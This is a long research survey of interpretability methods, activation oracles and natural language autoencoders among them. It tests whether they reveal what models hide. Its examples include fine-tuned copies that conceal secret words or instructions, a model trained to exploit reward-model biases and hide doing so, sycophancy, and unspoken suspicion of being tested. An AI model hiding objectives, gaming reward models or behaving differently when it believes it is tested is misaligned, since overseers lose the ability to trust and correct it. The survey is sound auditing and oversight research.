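In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) measured how well an oracle had learned to predict the words before and after those whose activations it received. They scored its predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that are predicted. The oracle scored 0.45 on preceding words and 0.38 on following ones. A language model that saw only the words whose activations the oracle received scored 0.20 and 0.30. The oracle's lead is much larger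 for the preceding words, as we'd expect if it recovers them from the activations.

Another problem, which Anthropic warns of in a post about the method, is that an oracle may draw a conclusion that the target model did not. For example, the target may have registered several clues that a user is Irish without combining them. An oracle trained to predict user traits could combine the clues itself and present the conclusion as the target's.

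### Secrets stored in the weights

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on the original models' activations and then applied them to fine-tuned copies. Anything a copy learned in fine-tuning was therefore absent from the oracles' weights, and the researchers chose prompts that didn't mention it.

In the Taboo task, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In a second task, the copies act as if the user has a particular gender but deny knowing it. In a third, a copy of Llama-3.3-70B follows instructions encoded in base64 and keeps them secret. The oracle recovered the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

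The base64 task is weaker evidence, because base64 is a standard encoding that a capable reader of the prompt could decode. Prompting the target model also revealed the encoded instructions more often than the oracle did. On the other two tasks, the oracle beat every prompting method, so it seems to have provided some information that was hard to get by prompting.

In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. Subtracting removes much of what the shared text contributes. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers could usually name the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as with an earlier method designed for such comparisons. On a rebuilt set of invented people, accuracy for open models was about 5% without oracle training and 14% with it.

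These results show that oracles can convey facts that neither the text nor their own training contains. But fine-tuning on one narrow behavior can leave unusually strong traces in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into much of the training to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that real training changes a model in more complicated ways.

### Identical words after different problems

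Jakkli and colleagues tried the released oracles on models that nobody had given a secret. In their most direct test, Qwen3-32B worked on 25 pairs of problems, with one version of each complete and the other missing a fact. For example, one problem gave either a swimming pool's length and width or only its floor area. The researchers picked 54 neutral phrases from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

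| Source of the activations | Oracle reports missing information |
|---|---|
| Complete problem, model's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, model's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the phrase from the complete run inserted | 57% |

In the first and last rows, identical phrases follow different problems, and the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. The difference between 78% and 59% disappears when the words are the same, so it probably came from the wording. The oracle never identified what was missing.

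Only the phrase was identical, and the text before it differed. An oracle could therefore have passed by recovering the earlier text, but this one failed to do even that. The study doesn't report a probe on the same activations, though, so we don't know whether the activations from a few neutral words carry usable information about the missing fact. A verdict can also stay the same while its probability changes.

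The oracle also did poorly on two other tests. When the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting "10" or "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. To test for sycophancy, Jakkli and colleagues used moral questions on which a hint about the user's opinion reliably flipped the model's answer, though its reasoning never mentioned the user. They compared ten runs with the hint and ten without. Given the whole response, the oracle separated them with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe scored 0.77, but this was measured on its own training examples.

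Many answers were also too vague to check. On a varied set of reasoning problems, a language model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic, for example that the model being explained was uncertain about its calculation. Others were specific but wrong. During a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

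### Why a model goes back over its work

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining backtracking, where a model stops to reconsider a step. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, the model writes "−4006." and then "Wait, but let me verify the last step again." The oracle might get only the activations for "−4006." and have to identify what the model was about to reconsider.

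About 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 answers. The oracle's net gain over that language model could be smaller, because the filter doesn't count cases where the language model was right and the oracle was wrong. Some of the 100 may also be lucky guesses. Giving the oracle activations from other problems would have helped to estimate how many.

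They then took problems the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, while keeping the probed words the same. In one case, the model originally checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, but in the edited version it checked the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to uncertainty "beyond the last digit". The new answer was correct, but the text just before the probed words already mentioned the units digit.

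In the 15 edited cases, the oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, gave its old answer in five and changed to a wrong answer in two. All eight correct updates repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. The oracle must have got those keywords from the activations, but a reader could get them by looking a few words further back in the text.

### Answers without activations, and two better results

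An oracle can also answer from its own knowledge, as it did in the test on topics that Chinese models censor. Jakkli and colleagues asked it what Qwen was hiding about Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the detention of Uyghurs. It detected censorship in five of nine cases with activations and in seven of nine without. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation also detected five. Activations clearly weren't necessary, though nine cases are too few to show that they made the answers worse. Fine-tuning also seems to have weakened the censorship that the oracle inherited from Qwen.

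A later version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every evaluation include both a run without activations and tasks that control for text inversion.

The oracle did better when it could choose between four possible reasons for backtracking. It picked the right one 66% of the time, against 47% for a text-only model that saw just the probed words, typically ". Wait". With 15 questions, that is about ten correct answers against seven. Even if the oracle answered correctly every question the text-only model did, plus three more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.25. The text-only model also didn't see the earlier reasoning, so the comparison gives little evidence about what the oracle adds to a full transcript.

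The steering result is more convincing. Jakkli and colleagues added a weak "pirate" vector to the model's activations while it answered a question about its day. The reply hardly changed, and a language model that read it flagged nothing unusual, but the oracle described the model as "contemplating the mysteries of the sea". With stronger steering, the model itself began to write "Ahoy, matey!".

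The oracle detected something here that a reader of the output had missed. But this was only one concept, and the oracle's training data about system prompts included instructions to talk like a pirate. Testing many concepts, including some absent from the training data, would show how general this ability is.

### Better scoring and better training questions

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer and colleagues argue that the oracles performed poorly partly because of how researchers used and scored them. Their main example is the oracle mentioned earlier that nearly always answered "No". Its AUROC on a sycophancy task was 0.83, far better than its accuracy suggested. Slightly rewording a question could also change accuracy by 20 percentage points.

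This is a good reason to use AUROC, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported near-chance AUROCs for sycophancy. The two groups may have computed them differently, and 20 runs give only a rough estimate. Bauer and colleagues also give no text reader's score to compare with their 0.83, so their result shows that the oracle can rank the cases, but not that it ranks them better than someone who reads the reasoning.

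The evidence is stronger on backtracking, where the original oracle's score rose from 1.26 to 2.10 out of 5 when it received 50 activations instead of one. The higher score beat that of the ordinary Qwen3-8B model reading the full text. More activations also make text inversion easier, so the rise alone proves little. Beating a model that already has the text is better evidence, although only the oracle had special training.

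Bauer and colleagues tried to remove that difference by training a model on the same task but giving it the text so far instead of the activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring a model whose transcript is available, though they could still help researchers audit different models or find out which activations contain a piece of information.

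They also changed the training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target's chains of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part. Its instructions were to write questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. A text reader can check whether a question is hard to answer from the text, but whether the activations contain the answer is partly a guess. The new oracles also receive activations from several layers, learn from text that the target model wrote, and get a stronger version of the injected activation.

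To measure progress, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven tests.

| AObench test | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers about identical words from different contexts |
| Taboo | Name a fine-tuned model's secret word |
| Persona | Answer questions about the system prompt in use |
| Missing information | Find the fact that a problem lacks |
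| Sycophancy | Tell whether the model is deferring to the user |
| Exam answers | Predict the answer the model would give if interrupted |
| Number prediction | Name the numbers involved in a calculation |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning |
| Domain confusion, hallucination, vagueness | Describe the reasoning without naming the wrong topic, inventing details or being generic |

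On a scale where 0 is chance, the overall score rose from 0.244 with the original training method to 0.435 with the new one. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. But a higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean more added information, because any fluent reader of the text could avoid the faults in the last row. Bauer and colleagues describe the gains in capability as marginal and those in ease of use as substantial.

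The activation sensitivity test is the most relevant one here, and the reported improvement on it is clear. It checks whether the answers differ meaningfully, so an oracle that recovers the earlier text from each context could still pass.

### Hold the text fixed and change the model's state

The better tests keep the text the same, change what happens inside the model, and check whether the oracle's answer changes to match.

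| How the state changes | What stays fixed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copies read the same prompt | All the text | Fine-tuning may leave unnaturally strong traces |
| The same phrase follows different contexts | Only the probed words | The oracle may recover the earlier text |
| Steering, with the model's output held constant | All the text | The added vector may not resemble anything the model does on its own |

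Fine-tuned copies of a model give the clearest results. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests four oracles on the Taboo task. Twenty copies of each target model, each with a different secret word, received the same 100 prompts, such as "Hint me". The researchers saved activations only from the prompt, before the model had written any hints. Someone who saw only the text could not tell the copies apart, so they could name the secret word at most 5% of the time on average. The oracles named it 17% to 65% of the time.

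We can convert these figures to bits. If n words are equally likely and the oracle is right with probability a, its answers carry at least

a · log₂ n − h(a)

bits about the word, where h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. With n = 20, the word holds 4.32 bits. An oracle that is right 65% of the time supplies at least 1.9 of them, and one that is right 17% of the time at least 0.08. Because the prompts are the same for every word, all of this is added information beyond the prompt.

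When Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the scores were useless for deciding which answers to trust, and one oracle's scores were higher on average when it was wrong. Sampling the answer twenty times and counting how often the most common word appeared worked much better. Letting the oracles choose from the 20 possible words raised accuracy for all of them and more than doubled it for one. An auditor who suspects a specific secret can therefore learn more from an oracle than an auditor who asks an open question.

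Steering has a theoretical advantage. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a real prompt could produce, so an oracle has no exact text to recover. The activations of a model steered toward pirates may still closely resemble those of a model reading about pirates, so researchers should also check that the oracle distinguishes the two.

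The same design works for other verbalizers, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applies it to natural language autoencoders.

### Blind spots for particular concepts

Tests with fine-tuned copies usually use an oracle trained on the original model. But an auditor may have only the suspect model, and an oracle trained on that model can be worse at finding the secret.

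In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They compared oracles trained on the original model, on a copy hiding the same word as the target, and on a copy hiding a different word. The table shows their results for copies that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the word game.

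| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the activations came from replies that contained hints, so these percentages don't show what the oracles add to the text. But all three kinds of oracle were tested on the same targets, so the text can't explain the differences between their scores.

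The hidden word was still present inside the failing oracles. A probe on their activations could identify which of the five words the target was hiding, although it may have relied partly on differences between the individual copies. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the correct word became more likely again. On a target that hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" or "moon" copy mostly missed that copy's word but not the other. The failing oracles usually remained confident, so an auditor could not rely on low confidence to detect the failures.

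Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same effect with models fixated on Italian food or military submarines. They suggest a simple explanation. Roughly, an activation for input x is

a(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is the model's average activation and δ(x) is the part specific to the input. The training questions are about the input, so the right answer never depends on μ, and the oracle learns to ignore it. If the model is always slightly inclined toward Italian food, that inclination is present in every training example too, and the oracle learns to ignore it as well. An oracle trained on a model without the fixation has no reason to do so.

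This explanation is only a sketch, but it fits both studies. It also implies that oracles work best when a clean earlier version of the model exists. There may be no such version if a tendency developed gradually during the model's original training. In that case, failing to detect the tendency is weak evidence that it is absent.

### Behavior that nobody planted

Secrets added by fine-tuning are deliberately kept out of the text, but a good reader can often predict a model's ordinary mistakes from the text. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether oracles help predict these ordinary mistakes. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

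They collected many such cases and had Claude Opus 4.8 predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behavior. Opus always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model. Their output sometimes changed Opus's answer, but the improvements and the new mistakes canceled out. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, both already visible in the transcript, but almost never described one as causing the other.

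Most of these behaviors were simple, and the questions were about causes. An oracle might still help when a model is concealing something. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) used tests closer to that case, including lies, sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. It reports a mean AUROC across five tests of 0.796 for a newer oracle and 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcript.

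The same study fine-tuned the target model to answer questions about its own behavior in a separate "observer" role. The observer, which can draw on both the transcript and the target's weights, scored 0.907. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same questions, scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the study presents as evidence of privileged access. But both did worse than the outside reader, which had no such training, so the training may have suited them badly. When the methods could reason before answering, the outside reader roughly matched the observer.

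## Natural language autoencoders: description, quotation and invention

An activation oracle answers a question, and the question can reveal the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this problem because it takes no question. Its verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, must rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026 and used it at Anthropic to audit Claude models before release. The training needs no labels, so researchers don't have to know in advance what an activation contains. But it doesn't require descriptions to be true or to be about the model's processing.

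### How an NLA learns

1. Run the target model on ordinary text and save the activation h of one token, from a middle or late layer.
2. Put h in the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer, a fine-tuned copy of the target, writes a description of at most about 500 tokens.
3. Give the description to the reconstructor, a copy of the target's layers up to the one h came from. A learned map turns its last activation into an estimate ĥ.
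4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

A plain copy of the target writes nonsense at step 2 because it has never received such an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". Claude Opus 4.5 read each text up to the chosen token and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Both halves of the NLA then learned from these descriptions. Claude saw only the text, so an NLA starts out as a summarizer of its input. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) attributes the readable English to the warm start and to a penalty applied during training, not to the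 goal of reconstruction.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start typically gives 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average.

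### What a high score leaves open

An activation depends only on the text and the target's weights, and the reconstructor starts with those weights. If the verbalizer copied the whole text, the reconstructor could rebuild the activation almost exactly. The score would be close to 1, but someone who already had the text would learn nothing from the explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA can't copy a whole text, because the training texts were longer than the longest description. The descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences, though this is not the dominant pattern. But even a short quotation can be enough to score well. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a reconstructor given the exact last 64 tokens of a text scored 0.81, slightly above the range for the finished NLAs.

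Their tests of whether descriptions recover known facts don't show whether the descriptions add anything beyond the input either, because a reader of the full input would probably pass the tests too. But the tests do show that FVE is a poor guide to usefulness across models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests.

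The reconstruction score can rise while an NLA becomes less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tracked several abilities during training on Qwen3-8B. All improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written and which technique might solve a mathematics problem, although reconstruction kept improving. One explanation they suggest is that longer training replaces information an auditor wants with information that helps more with reconstruction.

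The two halves of an NLA could also develop a private code, in which words carry information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests individual claims by reversing one and measuring how much worse reconstruction gets. It then repeats the test with an independently trained reconstructor that can't share a private code with the verbalizer. These checks are useful, but a plain summary of the input would also pass them.

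### False descriptions that reconstruct well

NLAs also invent things. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA against the input, the input supported 64% of claims about its theme, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Similarly, when Li and colleagues rebuilt text from a single activation, the result preserved the sentence structure but not the names. Some inventions may therefore be failed attempts to quote the input.

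Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were also more likely to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for repeated themes. These checks work only for claims about the input, which a reader could verify by reading it. A claim such as "the model suspects a test" can't be checked this way because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

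Denamganaï discusses an experiment in which researchers trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, but deliberately had Claude write warm-start descriptions that were related to the text and entirely untrue. For an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 broke the NLA's descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and judged how many were plausible, meaning true of the text.

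| Warm start | FVE after training | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful. Denamganaï notes that nobody had validated the language model used to judge the claims, and the target was a small, older model. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, with an FVE of only 0.61. Still, the judge would have to be very unreliable to produce a tenfold difference in plausibility between two NLAs with nearly equal reconstruction scores.

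A reconstructor can use false words as long as they vary consistently with the activation. If every description of a nurse used the word "pilot" instead, the reconstructor could learn to map "pilot" to the activation for a nurse. The false descriptions were also partly true, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, reached 0.67.

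Training removes material that never varies. When the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, it disappeared within 100 rounds. Training an NLA therefore probably removes a fixed opinion that Claude adds to every description, but it may not remove falsehoods that change with the text.

In a follow-up, one of the researchers trained an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens. The verbalizer quoted poorly, and after the warm start the whole NLA scored 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary one. After reinforcement learning it reached 0.67, about the same as the ordinary NLA, but by then it was writing more loose imitations than quotations. Given a text about paleo recipes, it produced a new passage about paleo cooking that ended on the correct last token, "macaron". The researcher described this as a quick run and was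 not very confident in it. NLAs that wrote summaries, falsehoods or imitations all scored between 0.67 and 0.70, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which of them an NLA is producing.

### Suspicions the model did not voice

The evidence that NLAs add something is separate from the training score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. It decides not to blackmail him and never mentions a test, but the NLA describes the scenario as "designed to manipulate me".

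Nobody can observe what the model suspected, so the researchers changed conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, and counted the model as aware of a test in that transcript if the description for any of those tokens referred to one.

| What they changed | Effect on the share of aware transcripts | What a text reader could notice |
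|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 where the model never voiced suspicion; 4% in internal coding sessions | The kind of task |
| A vector for "being tested", added or subtracted | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests | Nothing in the prompt, though the replies could differ |
| More realistic prompts | The same or lower on all eleven tests, with several differences within noise | The new wording |

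The NLA's output differed in sensible ways between tests and real use, and between original and realistic prompts. This doesn't show that the output adds information, because the input text differed too. Someone who read a multiple-choice chemistry question could also guess that it came from a test. Some descriptions named the benchmark, but the verbalizer may only have recognized its format. The right baseline would have been a language model that read the same transcripts and estimated how suspicious the target was of being tested.

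Adding the vector leaves the prompt unchanged, so it is better evidence and shows that the descriptions respond to the model's internal state. But the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA uses, so the verbalizer may have described only what they put there. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether the verbalizer is right about suspicions that arise naturally. The NLA also flagged fewer blackmail transcripts than the model's own words did, because a short remark in a long reply can easily fall outside the 50 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

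A case from the same audit comes closer to showing added information. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Few people would have predicted a Russian answer from an English message. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The model switched languages in all five transcripts, so we don't know how often the NLA would give a false alarm.

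Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into steering vectors. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet changed the rhyme about half the time. This is evidence of causal use, which is separate from added information and needs its own control. In a test on competition mathematics with Gemma-3-27B, researchers edited apparent mistakes out of descriptions and steered the model with the resulting vectors. This corrected 11 of 65 wrong answers, but vectors from unrelated problems corrected 10.

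The mathematics test also included a text-only baseline. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed why Gemma had made each error, once with the NLA's description and once without it. In 61% of cases, all three judges rated the two guesses as definitely the same. The causes of most errors were therefore either obvious from the problem and the wrong answer, or missing from the description.

### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

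Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether an NLA helps with a whole investigation. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, in the reward models that score answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit many of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

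Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target with different sets of tools. They succeeded if they found the root cause, which was that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases. Agents that could only talk to the target and use an NLA found this without access to the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. SAEs did not help because they revealed single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea connecting them.

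The baseline is strong because agents without the NLA could still question the target as much as they liked. The NLA therefore added something close to privileged information. The advantage disappeared when the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the Oxford documents, because a search for "reward model" found them almost at once. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found.

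The source of the information is less clear. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so its own weights already encoded the Oxford study. It may have drawn on those weights rather than on the target's activations, as the verbalizers trained on invented people did in Li and colleagues' experiments. The difference hardly matters for an audit, because the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but it matters for claims about what the target was representing at a given moment. Running the verbalizer on activations from a clean Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

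The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network named some of the target's biases but not the concept behind them. An auditor investigating an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

### Three secrets from one text

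For its secret-word test, *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* fine-tuned three copies of each of four base models to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". It used the verbalizers Anthropic had released for the base models, without further training, so they couldn't have learned which copy hid which word.

Across whole transcripts, the descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Those transcripts include hints that the models wrote themselves, so a reader might have guessed some of the words. The prompt and the formatting around it allow a cleaner comparison, because they were identical for the three copies and contained none of the words. In that text, the descriptions named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. A description was therefore at least four times as likely to name a word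 when the copy was hiding that word as when it was hiding another.

All of this is added information, as in the oracle tests with identical prompts, though fine-tuning may again have made the secrets unusually easy to find.

### Describing only the difference

Karvonen and colleagues had given an oracle the difference between two models' activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* does the same with NLAs, subtracting at the same token of the same text:

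Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original).

What remains can't be a simple restatement of the input, though it can still depend on the text, since fine-tuning may change how a model processes some topics more than others.

The verbalizers had never seen such differences in training, so the researchers first tested them on simpler arithmetic with activations. They used word analogies such as king − man + woman, which should give "queen". At the position of the word itself, the descriptions contained the correct answer 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

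For each of four models, they then compared 20 secret-keeping copies with the original, using neutral prompts. The descriptions named most of the secret words. The best positions for finding them were usually formatting tokens and system instructions that come before the user's message, so an auditor could find a secret without designing a prompt to draw it out.

The false-positive control described earlier, which checks each copy's descriptions for the other copies' words, ruled out "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". Without this control, both words would have counted as successes.

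A harder task was to identify the kind of harmful data, such as risky financial advice, used to fine-tune a model. An agent wrote a hypothesis from each method's output, and each hypothesis received a grade from 1 to 5.

| Method | Average grade over three models |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that combines several ways of reading differences | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
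| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five questions to each model, without activations | 1.80 |

Using the NLA worked better than questioning the models, though five questions are few for an audit. Its descriptions tended to open with a text's genre and format and mention finance only in passing, so the agent often overlooked the important part. The descriptions probably took this form because the warm start taught the verbalizer to describe documents.

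Further training can help. The researchers rewarded the NLA for naming the right word on six of the secret-keeping copies and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other copies' words mostly stayed below 2%. That low rate suggests that the verbalizer had become better at describing differences, not just more inclined to name nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share naming the secret rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

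Subtraction requires the original model and an NLA that works on both the original and the further-trained model. On a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extensive further training on code, reconstruction became so poor that the NLA was unusable.

### When the other reader is stronger

Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions directly with the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the document or NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations from that document. The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

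The model's activations therefore contained conclusions that the model couldn't report when asked. By Li and colleagues' definition, these conclusions are privileged information, even though they come from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, working from the text alone, did much better than either version of Qwen, so the descriptions probably save little work for someone who can use Opus. Measuring what they add would require giving Opus the text with and without the descriptions, which the study did not do.

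Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA's descriptions help explain a model's behavior. They showed Qwen a set of 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside each correct answer, followed by one with the mark beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. They checked the judge's decision by asking Qwen again without the misleading mark, so the test was about the model rather than the text. Neither longer training nor an improved NLA raised the judge's score much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, which would fit the finding of Karvonen, Ong and colleagues that NLAs did not help Opus predict the effects of editing a prompt.

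Rewarding true claims late in training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but only for claims that the judge could check against the text. When Bazzani and Mossing applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that is likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

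One reason Lindsey gives for urgency is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This matters for the choice of baseline because, as models write down less of their thinking, a reader of the transcript will miss more and a description of the activations can add more.

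## Written explanations: does the reader predict the model better with them?

This section covers the justifications that models write when asked why they gave an answer. The next section covers reasoning written before the answer. Justifications are easy to read, and anyone who can use a chatbot can ask for one, whereas reading activations requires access to the model's internals. But an explanation can raise a reader's score at predicting the model without giving the reader anything useful.

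A commonsense test includes the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" The target model answers "refrigerator" and might offer one of these explanations.

| Kind | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Good | Mushrooms spoil quickly unless they stay cold. |
| Empty | Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. |
| Leaking | The answer is refrigerator. |

The empty explanation restates the question with the answer filled in, and the leaking one gives the answer away. A reader will correctly predict the model's answer with either, but might still get it wrong with the good explanation. So if we only compare the reader's accuracy with and without the explanation, the good one can rank last.

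### Sorting explanations by whether they leak

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained a small language model as the reader. It learned to predict a target model's answer from the question, the explanation or both. An explanation counts as leaking if the reader gets the answer right from the explanation alone. For each question i, let

dᵢ = (1 if the reader is right with both, else 0) − (1 if it is right with the question only, else 0).

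Then

LAS = ½ (average dᵢ over leaking explanations + average dᵢ over the others).

The leaking and non-leaking groups count equally because leaking is so common. The reader's estimates suggest that human-written explanations leak about 85% of the time for commonsense questions and about 97% of the time in a test of whether one sentence implies another. A plain average would depend almost entirely on the leaking explanations.

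But because LAS weights the two groups equally, a few explanations can determine half the score. Suppose 970 of 1,000 explanations leak and raise the reader's accuracy by 10 points, while the other 30 lower it by 10. The average gain across all 1,000 is 9.4 points, but LAS is zero.

Adjusting for leakage changed the results a lot. In the sentence test, a reader given one model's explanations predicted that model's answers correctly 99.97% of the time, but LAS was only 4.3 points, the same as for human explanations. For another model, which wrote its explanations without seeing its own answer, the reader was right 93.7% of the time, but LAS was −15.8 points. The few explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead the reader.

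Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked, while LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings. People's opinions of an explanation are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what it adds. Scores for single explanations are also unreliable. When three of the researchers took the reader's place on 600 examples, their results matched the reader's on leakage in 78% of cases, but on the effect of the explanation in only 59%.

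LAS also doesn't remove the benefit of leaking. Suppose the reader guesses "pantry" from the mushroom question alone. After reading either the empty or the leaking explanation, the reader changes the guess to "refrigerator", so both explanations get the full score of 1 within the leaking group. The good explanation gets 1 only if the reader works out "refrigerator" from the need for cold.

### Comparing with an empty explanation

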